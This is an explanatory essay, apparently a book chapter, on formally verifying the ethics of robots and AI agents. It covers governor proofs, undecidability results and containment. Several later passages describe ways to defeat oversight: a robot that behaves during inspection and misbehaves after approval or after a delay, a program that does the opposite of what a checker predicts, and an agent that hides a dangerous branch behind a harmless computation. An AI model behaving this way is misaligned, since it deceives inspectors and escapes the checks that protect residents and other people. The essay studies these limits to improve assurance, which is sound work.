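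That is surprising, because if both humans approach the hole at once, the robot has to leave one of them. The robot's first move explains the result. A human has to move at least once before the robot can detect any danger, and by then the robot has always gone to the same far corner, the square closest to its goal that it can reach safely. Whenever both humans are in danger, the hole lies between the robot and H2. The robot has no safe path to H2, so the property does not require it to save her.

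The researchers also exported their model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. In the model, H1 never falls into the hole and H2 falls with a probability of 0.71875 (23/32), so both survive about 28% of the time. Winfield's real e-puck did worse, saving both in 9% of runs. Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to their cruder model, which lets the robot cross the whole grid in one step. Also, the e-pucks standing in for humans headed steadily for the hole, while the humans on the grid moved at random times. The calculated probabilities are therefore exact only for the grid model.

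The far corner reveals a real weakness in the engine, which simulates only one action ahead. On the first move nobody is in danger yet, so the engine doesn't rule out the corner, and it doesn't predict that the robot will be cut off from H2. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't predict when an action will leave it with only bad options. The attempted proof was useful here because its failure led them to look for the reason.

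### Checking the engine without a world

Because the results depended so much on the layout of the grid, the researchers also checked the engine by itself. They gave it four unnamed actions, each of which could have any combination of four predicted outcomes: the human falls into the hole, the robot falls in, the human has a collision, and the robot has a collision. AJPF explored all 2¹⁶ = 65,536 combinations of these 16 yes-or-no choices.

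The main property they proved is that the engine selects an action it predicts will let the human fall only if it predicts the same for every alternative. They also proved that it selects an action in which the robot falls only if, in every alternative, the robot falls or the human falls or has a collision. The engine therefore sacrifices the robot only when no alternative would be better for the human and none would save the robot without harming the human.

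These results hold for any layout of the room and any simulator, because AJPF checked every prediction the simulator could make about the four actions. But each prediction included at most one fall and one collision for "the human". With several people, the engine adds up their scores, so it would let one person fall to avoid bumping into three. The main property would then be false. AJPF could not detect this because none of the 65,536 combinations it checked included three people.

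### An aircraft with nowhere good to land

The code for a robot near a hole needs to cover only two kinds of accident, but most codes need to cover more. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, a 2013 conference paper by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, describes a program that ranks an uncrewed civilian aircraft's principles by how bad it is to violate them.

In normal flight, the aircraft uses plans that engineers have already checked against the Rules of the Air, the traffic rules for pilots. The ranking matters only when no plan applies or a plan has failed. The program then requests new plans from a separate planner, which labels each with the principles it might violate.

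The program compares two plans by their worst violations. If those are equally severe, it compares the next worst, and so on. In one scenario, the aircraft is low on fuel, can't find a safe landing site and has three options. The numbers in brackets give the severity of each violation, and the last column adds them up for comparison.

| Landing site | What the landing might violate | Worst | Sum |
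|---|---|---|---|
| Field with power lines | Protect critical infrastructure (4), avoid objects on the ground (3), low-flying rule (2), protect the aircraft (1) | 4 | 10 |
| Field with people | Avoid people (5), low-flying rule (2) | 5 | 7 |
| Empty public road | Protect critical infrastructure (4), low-flying rule (2) | 4 | 6 |

The aircraft chooses the road. The road and the field with power lines have equally severe worst violations, but the next worst is a 2 for the road and a 3 for the field. If the road were not available, the aircraft would choose the power lines over the people. A program that added up the severities would choose the people over the power lines, because the total is 7 for the people and 10 for the power lines.

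The ranking does not depend on how badly a plan violates a principle. A field with one person in it and a field with fifty would both count as a single violation of severity 5, so the aircraft would have no basis for choosing the first.

*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) presents a framework for choosing plans in this way. Dennis and Fisher restate its definition of an *ethical policy* as a finite set of principles, ordered by how unethical it is to violate each, with ties allowed. The 2016 article reports a proof that the agent always chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs".

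The 2013 paper shows what such a proof involves, though for a different emergency. Another aircraft approaches head on. The uncrewed aircraft turns right, as the Rules of the Air require, but the other keeps coming. The planner then offers three plans:

- turn left, which breaks the rule about turning right (2);
- return to base, which risks a collision with an aircraft (4);
- make an emergency landing, which risks a collision with an aircraft (4) and with objects on the ground (3), and breaks the low-flying rule (2).

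AJPF let the other aircraft appear or disappear at any moment, so that each plan might succeed or fail. The search covered 54 states and took less than half a minute for each property. Dennis and colleagues proved that whenever the chosen plan violated a principle, every untried plan violated a principle at least as severe.

This is slightly less than proving that the aircraft always makes the most ethical choice. Returning to base and landing have equally severe worst violations, so the verified property would also hold for an aircraft that tried landing first and needlessly put people's property at risk. Dennis and colleagues say that engineers can rule this out with further properties of the same kind.

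### Asimov's laws, two options at a time

The aircraft was hypothetical, and its program was written in a language the researchers had developed for the purpose. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019) checked a governor that also ran on a real NAO humanoid. They say they believe the result is the first formally verified ethical robot, but note that they demonstrated it only in a simple laboratory test.

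Their governor is a successor to Vanderelst and Winfield's ethical layer, which gave each option a single score. Scores are awkward for a model checker, because they can take a vast or even infinite number of values, and people find it hard to tell from a score why one option beat another. The new governor compares options in pairs and asks, in this order:

1. Which option keeps the human further from danger?
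2. Which takes the robot closer to where the human has ordered it to go?
3. Which keeps the robot further from danger?
4. If the human is close to danger, which requires less walking? If not, which lets the robot wait longer at the place where it will intercept the human?

The governor chooses between options using the first question that has a clear answer, so an option that puts a person in danger can no longer beat a safe one by obeying an order, as it could under the old formula. The governor also treats two distances from danger as equal if both exceed a threshold (1.5 metres in most of the trials), so the robot will not disobey an order just to keep someone four metres from danger instead of three.

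The pairwise comparisons make the search manageable because AJPF doesn't have to try every possible distance. It tries only three answers to each of the first three questions: the first option is better, the second is better, or they are equal. With two options, the search covered 1,192 states and took less than a minute for each of three properties, one for each law. For example, the property for the second law is that if the robot chooses the option that obeys the order less well, the other option would have put the human in more danger.

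Checking three options was much harder than checking two, because there are more pairs to compare. Two options make one pair, three make three pairs and four make six. Counting only the three laws, each pair has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible results, so three pairs have 27³ = 19,683 and six pairs have about 387 million. The researchers stopped their first search with three options after a week.

Many of these combinations are impossible. The search included cases in which A is safer than B, B is safer than C and C is safer than A, which can't happen with distances. These circles have no best option, so the governor picked none. AJPF therefore quickly refuted the property that the governor always picks an option. After the researchers excluded the circles, AJPF proved this property and the three laws. The proofs of the laws covered 1,708,076 states and took between 64 and 76 hours each.

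Bremner and colleagues support the exclusion with an informal proof about objects in space. For assumptions that are harder to justify, they suggest a runtime monitor that reacts if an assumption of the proof does not hold. The monitor would at least signal to the robot that its next actions are unverified.

The paper justifies checking only three options on the grounds that the governor's planner suggests three places to intercept a human. But in the trials the planner added these to the two tables that the robot was already considering, which made five. Most of this gap can be closed because the chosen option has to beat each of the others in a direct comparison, and AJPF has checked every direct comparison. This argument doesn't rule out a mistake in the code that goes through the list, such as skipping the fifth option.

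### Correct proofs about the wrong thing

AJPF received only the results of comparing distances with the 1.5-metre threshold, not the threshold itself, so the proof would be the same if a programmer had typed 0.15 instead. The robot would then treat a person 20 centimetres from danger as no worse off than one two metres away, and might follow an order instead of stepping in.

A mistake in the ranks could go undetected in the same way. In another scenario from the 2013 aircraft paper, an uncrewed aircraft's brakes fail on the runway. It can turn left into the runway lights, turn right towards a member of staff or go straight on towards an aircraft with people on board. The text gives hitting that aircraft a severity of 4 and damaging the uncrewed one a severity of 1, but the printed program swaps these numbers, which would send the uncrewed aircraft straight on. Dennis and colleagues report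 that their aircraft turned left, so the swap is probably a mistake in the listing. But a proof that the program always chooses the plan with the lowest-ranked violations would still succeed with the ranks reversed.

A property that lists the principles in the intended order would reveal the mistake, and Dennis and colleagues wrote such properties for the approaching aircraft. This is a good reason to have someone other than the programmer write the property, working from the promised code rather than from the program.

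The property being checked may also be wrong. In Bremner and colleagues' paper, the formula printed for Asimov's first law seems to compare the two options backwards. If its symbol means what the text says it means, the formula requires that the robot never choose the option that is better for the human. The sentence next to it gives the intended meaning, and the researchers have published their files, so anyone can look up what AJPF actually checked. A family told only that its care robot has been "formally verified" can't look up which property was checked.

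Dennis and Fisher write that the Asimov proof did not validate whether the chosen priorities match the values of the people affected. They therefore distinguish two kinds of property. The first is that the program applies its ethical theory correctly, which is usually proved by showing that it always chooses the least bad option. The second is that the theory gives the right results in particular scenarios, such as a fire in the smart home. The company would need to prove both for its care robot, since a robot that applied the three rules perfectly would still leave a resident on the floor if she had turned the camera off.

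### What the robot believes and what is true

Even when the rules and the property are right, all these proofs concern only what a program does given its beliefs. Suppose the company has proved that the care robot calls for help whenever it believes that the resident has fallen. If its detector recognises 95 of every 100 falls, the robot will call for help after at most 95 of them. The proof would still hold if the detector were broken and the robot never called anyone.

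False beliefs can lead a governor to break prohibitions too. The medicine dispenser's governor blocks a second painkiller if it believes the last dose was less than six hours ago. If a sensor jams and the program never records the first tablet, the governor will apply its rule correctly and still allow a second tablet too soon, breaking the promise to the resident.

Fisher and his co-authors accept this limit. Bremner and colleagues concede that a proof can't guarantee the right outcome in an unpredictable world, and claim only that it can show that the robot acts "for the right reasons". They give several arguments for dividing the work this way.

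Nobody can describe a robot's surroundings, such as a kitchen or the sky, completely enough for a proof about everything that might happen there. Engineers can avoid this problem by testing the governor on every possible input. The proof then holds even in surroundings nobody anticipated, as long as the inputs cover everything the sensors might report.

Second, certification authorities have not had to certify a program that replaces the pilot's judgement before. Dennis and colleagues point out that the authorities are familiar with sensors, engines and autopilots, which ordinary aircraft also have. People assume that a pilot will break the Rules of the Air to save lives and won't use the aircraft to commit murder, but they cannot check this in advance. A program's decisions, however, can be inspected. Fisher, Dennis and Webster write in *Verifying autonomous systems* that methods for certifying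 systems that decide for themselves are urgently needed.

The division is a sensible way to organise the work, but "the right reasons" is a generous description. A doctor who prescribes without reading the patient's notes may reason perfectly from what she believes, but we would still blame her for not checking. The care robot's program should perhaps treat an hour without any signal from the fall detector as a fault rather than as an hour without falls. Engineers can write such a rule and extend the company's proof to show that the governor follows it, because the rule concerns what the program does when information is missing. The company still has to test how often the sensors are wrong.

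A proof also makes the tests easier to interpret. If the company stages 500 falls and the robot fails to call after 20 of them, the fault could be anywhere in the robot. If the company has already proved that the robot always tries to call when it believes someone has fallen, the engineers can concentrate on the detector and the phone.

### Programs on paper and programs in machines

An older objection applies even if all the robot's beliefs are true. In *Program verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that the idea of verifying programs depends on an ambiguity. People can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a program running on a computer is a causal model of that structure, and logic alone can't establish what a physical thing will do. He concluded that a generally applicable and completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance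 is "not even a theoretical possibility".

The article angered some computer scientists. *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the same magazine, denied that the article was a serious analysis and accused Fetzer of misrepresenting the field by assuming that verification was meant to provide an absolute guarantee.

Both sides seem partly right. Even if the dispenser's program is proved to release one tablet, two tablets can stick together, or a failing memory chip can change the recorded time of the last dose. But an engineer who has ruled out every mistake in the governor's logic has achieved a lot. She still has to test the hardware, just as bridge builders calculate with idealised beams and then inspect the steel.

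Fetzer's objection counts against some claims people make for these proofs. The 2013 aircraft paper concludes that "we can be certain the agent will always make the most ethical choices". The 2016 article's wording, "to the best of its beliefs", is more careful, but the claim still assumes that the computer executes the program correctly.

The objection is also a reason to examine the steps between a researcher's proof and the program a robot runs. In 2015, Dennis and colleagues checked an actual program, but it was their new version, and the e-pucks had run on the earlier Python program. In 2019, Bremner and colleagues started from the NAO's own Python program but automatically translated its rules into a form that AJPF could run, so AJPF checked a model of the program. A mistake in the translation could hide a fault. For full assurance, they recommend developing a model checker that works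 directly on Python. That would remove the translation step, but Fetzer could still object that the proof doesn't cover the computer running the program.

### Larger codes and learned parts

All these proofs concern small codes. Bremner and colleagues needed about three days per property for three options and a handful of comparisons, on an ordinary desktop computer from the 2010s. They attribute part of that time to AJPF, which is slow because it can check real programs, although they used it on a model. A faster machine would help, but not much if each further option multiplies the number of cases by thousands.

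Designers of larger governors may therefore rely on testing, as De Sanctis and colleagues did with their enforcer. Dyoub and Lisi's 2025 paper reviews earlier work that combined an ethical machine with a formal evaluation of it, and the 2015 consequence engine still features prominently in their review.

It would make sense to design the care robot so that only a small part needs a proof. The dispenser's governor depends only on whether six hours have passed since the last dose, whether the prescription is still valid and whether the sensor is working. If each answer can be yes, no or unknown, there are 27 combinations, and a checker could go through all of them almost instantly. The company could then repeat the proof after every update.

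Learned components also make proofs harder. Dennis and Fisher distinguish systems that apply an explicit ethical theory from systems that learn ethical behaviour from data. They think formally verifying purely learned systems may be beyond current capabilities, and that any results would be probabilities based on strong assumptions.

Sometimes, though, a machine learns rules that people can read. Anderson and Anderson's GenEth system, which Bremner and colleagues describe, learns an ethical principle in logical form from ethicists' judgements about cases. Dennis and Fisher expect existing methods to work on such rules. The engineer could then prove that the program follows the learned principle, but would still have to ask whether the principle is good.

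A company can also use a learned component without proving anything about it, by treating its output as an unpredictable input. If the aircraft's planner were a neural network, the proof would still show that the program chose the best of whatever plans the network suggested, according to their labels. But the aircraft might land in a crowded field if the network labelled it as empty, and the program could not choose the empty road if the network never suggested it. The care robot also depends on learned systems, to recognise falls and understand speech, and these still need testing because a proof about its governor does not cover them.

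## Why no method can check every robot program

Bremner and colleagues needed about three days of computing to prove one property of a small governor. An inspector who has to approve robots from hundreds of makers would rather have a single tool that takes any robot's program and a rule, and reports whether the robot will always keep the rule. The computer scientists Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann think it important that people can verify what makers promise about their robots' programs, but in *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour* (2021) they conclude that no tool can do this for every robot.

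Their work extends a result that Alan Turing published in 1936, before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer.

### The halting problem

Some programs eventually stop, while others run forever, often because of a mistake. The *halting problem* is to determine, from a program's text and its input, whether the program will stop. Turing proved that no algorithm (a step-by-step procedure a computer could carry out) gives the right answer in every case. Yes-or-no problems for which no such algorithm exists are called *undecidable*.

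Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, give a short version of the proof. It supposes that the algorithm exists and derives a contradiction:

1. Suppose that a program called Predictor takes any program and any input, and always reports correctly whether the program would stop on that input.
2. A programmer uses Predictor to write a second program, Contrary. Given the text of any program, Contrary runs Predictor to find out whether that program would stop if its input were its own text. If the answer is yes, Contrary loops for ever. If the answer is no, Contrary stops.
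3. She gives Contrary its own text. If Predictor reports that Contrary will stop, Contrary loops for ever. If Predictor reports that it will run for ever, it stops.

Predictor is wrong either way, so it can't exist.

If we run a program and it stops, we have our answer, but if it is still running after a year, it may stop tomorrow or never. A program's length is little help in guessing how long to wait. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) gives examples from Turing machines, the simple imaginary computers that Turing used in his proof. One with five working states runs for 47,176,870 steps and then stops, while one with six runs for more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps.

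### A care robot with a puzzle

Suppose a programmer makes the care robot simulate some other program, the puzzle, a few steps at a time between its ordinary tasks. While the puzzle is running, the robot gives medicine exactly as prescribed. If the puzzle ever stops, the robot gives the resident an extra tablet. The robot therefore breaks the promised rule about medicine if and only if the puzzle stops.

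A perfect checker for that promise would solve the halting problem. To find out whether any program stops, we could build it into the care robot as the puzzle and run the checker on the result. If the checker found that the robot always keeps its promise, we would know that the program never stops. No method can solve the halting problem, so there is no perfect checker.

Watching the robot would not be enough either. If it simulates 1,000 steps a second and the puzzle is the five-state machine, it gives the extra tablet after about 13 hours, and a patient tester would see it. If the puzzle takes ten years, the robot would pass every test the company could practically run.

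Whether a program is safe may also depend on a question that nobody can answer yet. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and does something forbidden only if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, holds that no such number exists, but mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted it. An inspector could understand every one of the program's few lines, but she would have to prove the conjecture to certify that the program is safe. The program passed all of Pérez-Acle's tests, which ranged from ten to a million steps.

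The rule itself is perfectly precise in these examples. What is missing is a procedure that can always confirm that a program keeps it. Pérez-Acle calls a group of programs *confirmable* if some procedure eventually confirms every program in the group and never confirms one outside it. On programs outside the group, the procedure may run for ever. Whether breaches and compliance are confirmable depends on the kind of promise:

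| Kind of promise | Example for the care robot | Breaches confirmable? | Compliance confirmable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never do something | It never gives medicine beyond the prescription | Yes | No |
| Keep a secret | It tells visitors the same things whatever the resident's letters contain | No | No |
| Eventually respond | It calls for help at some time after every fall | No | No |

Running the program for long enough will reveal a breach of the medicine rule, but it may not reveal breaches of the other two. If the robot with one set of letters tells a visitor something that the robot with another set hasn't mentioned, the second robot may still mention it later. Similarly, a robot that hasn't called for help may still do so, unless the rule has a time limit, which moves the rule into the first row.

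### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice showed that many properties besides halting are undecidable. *Rice's theorem* concerns properties that depend only on what a program computes, not on how its text is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property.

Franco and Gershenson (2026) state the theorem formally in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*. Let φ_p be the function that program *p* computes, which gives the program's output for each input on which it stops and no value for other inputs. Let *C* be a set of programs such that any two programs *p* and *q* with φ_p = φ_q are either both in *C* or both outside it. An algorithm can decide which programs are in *C* only if *C* is empty or contains every program.

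The theorem covers only properties of what programs compute. It doesn't cover whether a program has more than 1,000 instructions, for example, which anyone can find out by counting them. Alfonseca and colleagues loosely describe the theorem as covering any property that some programs have and some don't.

*Intent-Driven Computing* (2026), which proposes a way to govern AI agents, presents the theorem as a trade-off. For arbitrary programs, no analysis of behaviour can be all three of sound (it never approves a bad program), complete (it approves every good one) and certain to finish. A tool that rejects everything is sound and always finishes, but is useless. Practical tools give up some completeness to stay sound, so they reject some good programs or report the result as unknown.

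### Robots that never stop

Rice's theorem is about programs that take an input, compute something and may or may not stop. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann point out that a robot's program keeps receiving new inputs and must respond to each in finite time. They therefore made a model of robots and proved separate results for it.

In the model, a robot repeats a cycle of sensing, planning and acting. Its program and current data determine what it does. The data cover its internal state and its surroundings, including the other robots it can interact with. All programs are in the same programming language, and programmers can combine parts of existing programs into new ones. The robots don't learn. An observer knows a robot's program and can watch and judge its actions for any finite time.

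The first theorem allows robots unlimited memory. It covers any property that some robot always has but would lose if its program switched to certain other actions. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann construct a robot much like the one with the puzzle. In each cycle it does its ordinary work and runs the next 100 steps of some Turing machine. Because it runs only 100 steps at a time, it always finishes its cycle. If the machine ever stops, the robot switches to the other actions and loses the property. An algorithm that could tell whether any given robot always has the property would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

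A simulated Turing machine may need more and more memory, but real robots have a limited amount. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann's main theorem therefore doesn't assume unlimited memory or use the halting problem. It concerns a single interaction in which one robot sends another a message meant to influence it.

### A program that does the opposite

Suppose two robots work in a care home. One, the receiver, has a tablet ready for a resident only an hour after her last dose. The other, the sender, can send it either "wait" or "give it now". The home's code forbids robots to advise a dose beyond the prescription. An inspector has a checker that takes the sender's program, the receiver's program, and the receiver's current state and situation, and predicts whether the sender's message will follow this rule.

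A programmer can defeat the checker with a program that works as follows:

1. The sender reads the receiver's program.
2. It runs the checker to find out whether a robot with *that* program would keep the rule if it were the sender.
3. If the answer is yes, it sends "give it now". If the answer is no, it sends "wait".

She installs this program on both robots. The receiver's program is now the same as the sender's, so the checker's answer in step 2 predicts what the sender itself is about to do. The sender then does the opposite. When the inspector runs the checker on the same interaction, he gets the same wrong answer.

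This argument relies on some of the model's technical assumptions. A sender's message could normally depend on its own state, so the checker's answer about one robot might not apply to another with the same program. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann avoid this with a list of exceptional situations, such as those in an operating theatre, in which the message depends only on the receiver. They also require the checker to be *feasible*, meaning that its time and memory use must stay within bounds set by the size of its inputs, so that a robot can run it. Step 2 applies only if the receiver's program is no longer than the sender's, because the sender needs room for a copy.

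The theorem covers every *non-trivial* property. A property is non-trivial if, in at least one exceptional situation, one possible message would satisfy it and another would violate it, whichever robots are involved. For such a property, no feasible checker is right about every pair of robots, and if robots have unlimited memory, no checker at all is. This holds even for a disputed property such as being ethical, and even if the inspector's own opinion decides which messages count as ethical.

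Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann state that the result covers any deterministic checker, "algorithmic or otherwise". The argument depends on the robot being able to consult the checker. If the checker is an ordinary program, a programmer could in principle build a copy into the robot, so keeping the inspector's copy secret would not help. If the checker were a device that no computer could imitate, the inspector could keep it away from the robot and the argument would fail. Nobody has such a device, so this exception has little practical use.

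The feasibility requirement leaves a more realistic exception to the theorem. An inspector's computer may be millions of times as powerful as the robot's. If the checker needs all of that power, the robot can't run it, so it can't do the opposite of what the checker predicts. The theorem doesn't rule out such a checker for robots with limited memory, though it could require enormous computing resources.

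Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann also conclude that observers can't in general rely on an "ethical governor". This is too sweeping if it refers to governors like Arkin's. The checker in the theorem has to use the sender's program to predict its message, whereas a governor can wait until the program has produced the message and then check it. In the care home, it would block "give it now" however the sender's program arrived at it. By the definition of a non-trivial property, whether either message is acceptable doesn't depend on the sender.

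They suggest keeping robots verifiable by either limiting which programs makers may use or avoiding non-trivial properties. As an example of the second approach, they propose that a driverless car in a dilemma should always put its passengers' survival first. But this rule seems to be non-trivial by their own definition, since one robot could still advise the car to sacrifice its passengers. Removing the ability to break the rule would be more effective. For example, if the care robots could not send each other advice about medicine, there would be no such message to predict.

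### Misbehaving after the inspection

The main theorem concerns a prediction about one interaction. In a follow-up, *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*, Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022) return to whether a robot will *always* keep a rule. They treat a robot's behaviour as an endless stream of inputs and outputs and prove a counterpart to Rice's theorem. Their result applies to robots that can do any computation a Turing machine can, either themselves or through an outside computer. It also requires that breaking the rule still counts as a violation when the robot does nothing for a while first.

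They then consider an inspector who has the robot's program and can also test the robot in any situations she likes for a finite time, after which she must approve or reject it. The robot can follow her progress and learn her verdict. Their proof uses a robot that keeps the rule throughout the test, then later breaks it if she approves the robot and keeps it for ever if she rejects the robot, so her verdict is wrong either way.

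The inspector could prevent this trick by refusing to tell the robot her verdict. But the programmer could have the robot start misbehaving a year after installation, and no finite test can rule out every date. Reading the program might reveal the delay, but no method of reading and testing will expose every such robot.

### Railway switches and superintelligence

Englert and colleagues reached a similar conclusion earlier, in a paper against autonomous weapons. They imagine an engineer with a criminal past who installs the control program for a railway switch. She hands over the complete program to a robot guard, which should release her if the program can never direct a train onto a track where people are working, and otherwise keep her in custody. The guard has all the information it needs, and there is a right decision, but no algorithm can find it for every program she might have written.

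Demanding a program that always finishes quickly would exclude endless loops, but the guard would still face the halting problem. Suppose the engineer chooses a puzzle and writes a program that accepts a signal of any length and simulates one step of the puzzle for each bit. If the puzzle stops within those steps, the program switches the train onto the workers' track, and otherwise it leaves the switch alone. The program always finishes, in a time roughly proportional to the length of the signal. But some signal will endanger the workers if and only if the puzzle eventually stops, so to check that the program is safe, the guard must determine whether it does.

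Alfonseca and colleagues apply the halting problem to *superintelligence*, a hypothetical machine much more intelligent than any person. They consider a program that first runs an arbitrary program on some input and then harms people. The combined program does harm if and only if the arbitrary program stops, so no algorithm can decide in every case whether a program will harm people. They infer that nobody can contain a superintelligence.

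That inference depends on a demanding definition of containment. Alfonseca and colleagues require a containment method to stop the machine when it would do harm and let it act in every other case, and they have shown that no method can do both perfectly. A method that stopped the machine whenever there was any doubt might still protect everyone, but it would also block many harmless and useful actions. That trade-off is often worthwhile for a medicine dispenser.

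Franco and Gershenson find the same obstacle in AI agents that use a language model to write programs and then run them. They describe an agent that runs a harmless program and, if that program ever finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether the agent will do anything dangerous means predicting whether the harmless program will finish. The same problem would arise with a care robot that could write or download new programs.

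They also warn that agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together. Suppose a resident has two care robots, and each leaves six hours between the doses it gives but has no information about the other. Each may come with a valid proof that it never gives a tablet too soon after its own last one, but together they could still give her two tablets within five minutes.

### Does this matter for real robots?

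These theorems show that no method can check every possible program, but a customer wants to know about only one. It is still possible to prove that a particular dispenser keeps its rule, and researchers have produced such proofs for small governors. Hard cases also seem to be rare. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and concluded that the obstacle comes from programs designed to cause trouble, not from typical ones.

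This is reassuring about honest mistakes, but companies don't write random programs, and a company with something to hide may well write one designed to cause trouble. Englert and colleagues add that a typical program is hard to define, since there are infinitely many programs and the proportions depend on how they are encoded. Checkers can also fail on programs of modest size. Pérez-Acle proves that if a checker never approves a bad program and takes *n* bits to describe, it fails to approve some good program of about *n* bits. A one-megabyte checker therefore fails to approve some good program of about a megabyte, which is small for a robot.

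A better reply is that makers can restrict themselves to programs they can prove correct. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, argue that a system's architecture should guarantee that it does what people want, since nobody can reliably check this afterwards for an arbitrary system. They start with a finite set of components and operations proved to have the desired property. If every way of combining them preserves the property, engineers can build an unlimited number of systems that have it. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen likewise call for methods that make programs correct by construction.

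The drawback is that some good programs no longer qualify. Pérez-Acle shows that an inspector doesn't have to classify every program, as long as she has a checkable list that includes all the programs she must admit and none that she must refuse. The list may include or omit any other program. For the dispenser, the only programs she must admit might be, for example, those that follow a standard design.

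Alfonseca and colleagues object that restricted programs would be useless for a superintelligence, because we would want it to solve problems such as epidemics and climate change. They may be right, but the part of the care robot that releases tablets does not need to solve arbitrary problems. The restriction is harder to accept for the whole robot, which has to cope with whatever happens in the home.

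### Machines that always stop

Melo and colleagues also propose that an AI system should always stop after a finite number of steps. An earlier version of their paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), gives the details. A simple neural network stops after a fixed amount of computation. If its input always has *L* bits, there are 2*ᴸ* possible inputs, and an engineer could in principle check the network's output for each.

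The 2024 version claims more generally that if engineers can be sure a system halts, they can also decide its other properties. The railway switch is a counterexample. Its program always halts, and quickly, but whether it is safe is undecidable because a signal can have any length. The neural network's properties are decidable because the length of its input is limited.

A robot also runs in a loop. The network that detects a fall may stop after every image, but the robot then takes another, perhaps for years. Melo and colleagues recognise that loops can bring undecidability back, and suggest a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps. The care robot could shut down and restart every night, but it would have to keep a record of when it gave the last tablet. Each run would then depend on the one before, so the limit on steps would have to cover the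 robot's whole working life.

Guaranteed halting is more clearly useful for a governor. Melo and colleagues describe a filter that waits for a component's output, checks it against a rule and, if the output fails, replaces it with an acceptable one. This works for any component that is certain to stop, provided the filter can check the rule. If the component might never stop, the filter could wait forever. In the dispenser, the acceptable substitute would be to release nothing.

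They stress that halting doesn't make a system good. For example, a machine that always stops within a second can still give someone the wrong tablet before it stops.

### Finite but enormous

The most obvious objection is that real computers are finite, so strictly speaking nothing about them is undecidable. A computer with *M* bits of memory has at most 2*ᴹ* states. If it runs without new input and returns to an earlier state, it will repeat the same steps forever. An inspector could therefore determine whether it stops by running it until it either stops or repeats a state. If it does receive input, she could search every state it might reach.

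Every extra yes-or-no variable doubles the number of possible states, a problem engineers call *state explosion*. With 300 variables there are 2³⁰⁰ states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A computer that checked a billion billion states a second would need more than 10⁶⁴ years to check them all. The care robot would need 300 variables to record whether it had given a tablet in each hour of 12 and a half days.

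Melo and colleagues accept that a design with 2 to the power of a million states would be hopeless to check, and propose designs with around 2⁸⁰ states. That is still optimistic, because searching them all at a billion states a second would take about 38 million years.

Model checkers can often avoid visiting states one by one, for example by treating large groups of similar states together, so they can sometimes check a program with 300 variables. But no known shortcut works for every program. Franco and Gershenson prove that deciding the safety of an agent with limited memory, values and running time is *PSPACE-complete*. This means it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. Most computer scientists doubt that such problems have a fast general solution.

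The company could instead limit the promise to a fixed period, such as the ten years the robot is likely to last. The inspector could then also ignore puzzles that would take longer than that to stop, since residents need not worry about them. Pérez-Acle shows that a time limit makes every rule checkable, but that any checker that is always right must, for some programs, take about as long as running them for the whole period. A fast computer might get through ten years of the robot's computing in much less time, but the inspector would also have to consider the different things that could happen in the home over those ten years.

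Careful design can help verification more than a faster computer can. If a small, reliable timer reports only whether six hours have passed since the last dose, one variable replaces 300 hourly entries, but someone must also verify the timer.

### Who has to supply the evidence

Checking a proof is much easier for an inspector than finding one. A proof that a computer can check is a finite list of steps, so the computer always finishes confirming that each step follows from the ones before. The search for a proof may go on forever, and if the inspector hasn't found one, she can't tell whether the program is bad or the proof is just hard to find.

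The company is in a much better position to find the proof than an inspector who receives a finished program. Its engineers should know why the program is supposed to keep the rule, and they can change the program if they can't prove that it does. Englert and colleagues therefore recommend requiring producers of intelligent machines to supply a specification, the program and a computer-checkable proof that the program meets the specification. For a promised code, someone would also have to check that the specification correctly expresses the code.

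If the company supplies no proof, the inspector can refuse to certify the robot as verified, even though she hasn't shown that it will break its promise. This will exclude some harmless robots, which is unfair to their makers but less serious than approving a robot that gives people too much medicine. For promises that depend on learned parts, such as the fall detector, the company should supply test results as well.

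Englert and colleagues worry that governments will use undecidability to excuse the crimes of autonomous weapons, by calling each one "an unfortunate yet *provably* unavoidable exception". A company could try the same excuse if its robot gave someone an overdose. But the theorems show only that no method works for every program, and the company didn't have to sell one that it couldn't verify. If the robot's program contained the search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, the engineers couldn't prove that the robot would never give an extra tablet, but they could delete the search.

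## Testing machines whose behaviour is learned

The company can supply a proof for the care robot's dispenser, whose governor decides from a few facts, but not for the network that recognises a resident lying on the floor. The network works from camera images, and even a tiny image of 100 by 100 black or white dots has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. Its behaviour also depends on often millions of numerical weights set in training, and no single weight corresponds to a rule that an engineer could read and compare with the code.

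The main obstacle is the specification, and a faster computer would not remove it. To prove that the network reports every fall, an engineer would first have to define, in terms of pixels, which images show a person who has fallen. Nobody knows how to write that definition, and a company that had it could program it into the robot instead of training a network. Engineers can prove narrower things about some networks, for instance that slightly darkening a particular image never changes how the network classifies it, but a detector that misses everyone in a dark dressing gown could still pass that check.

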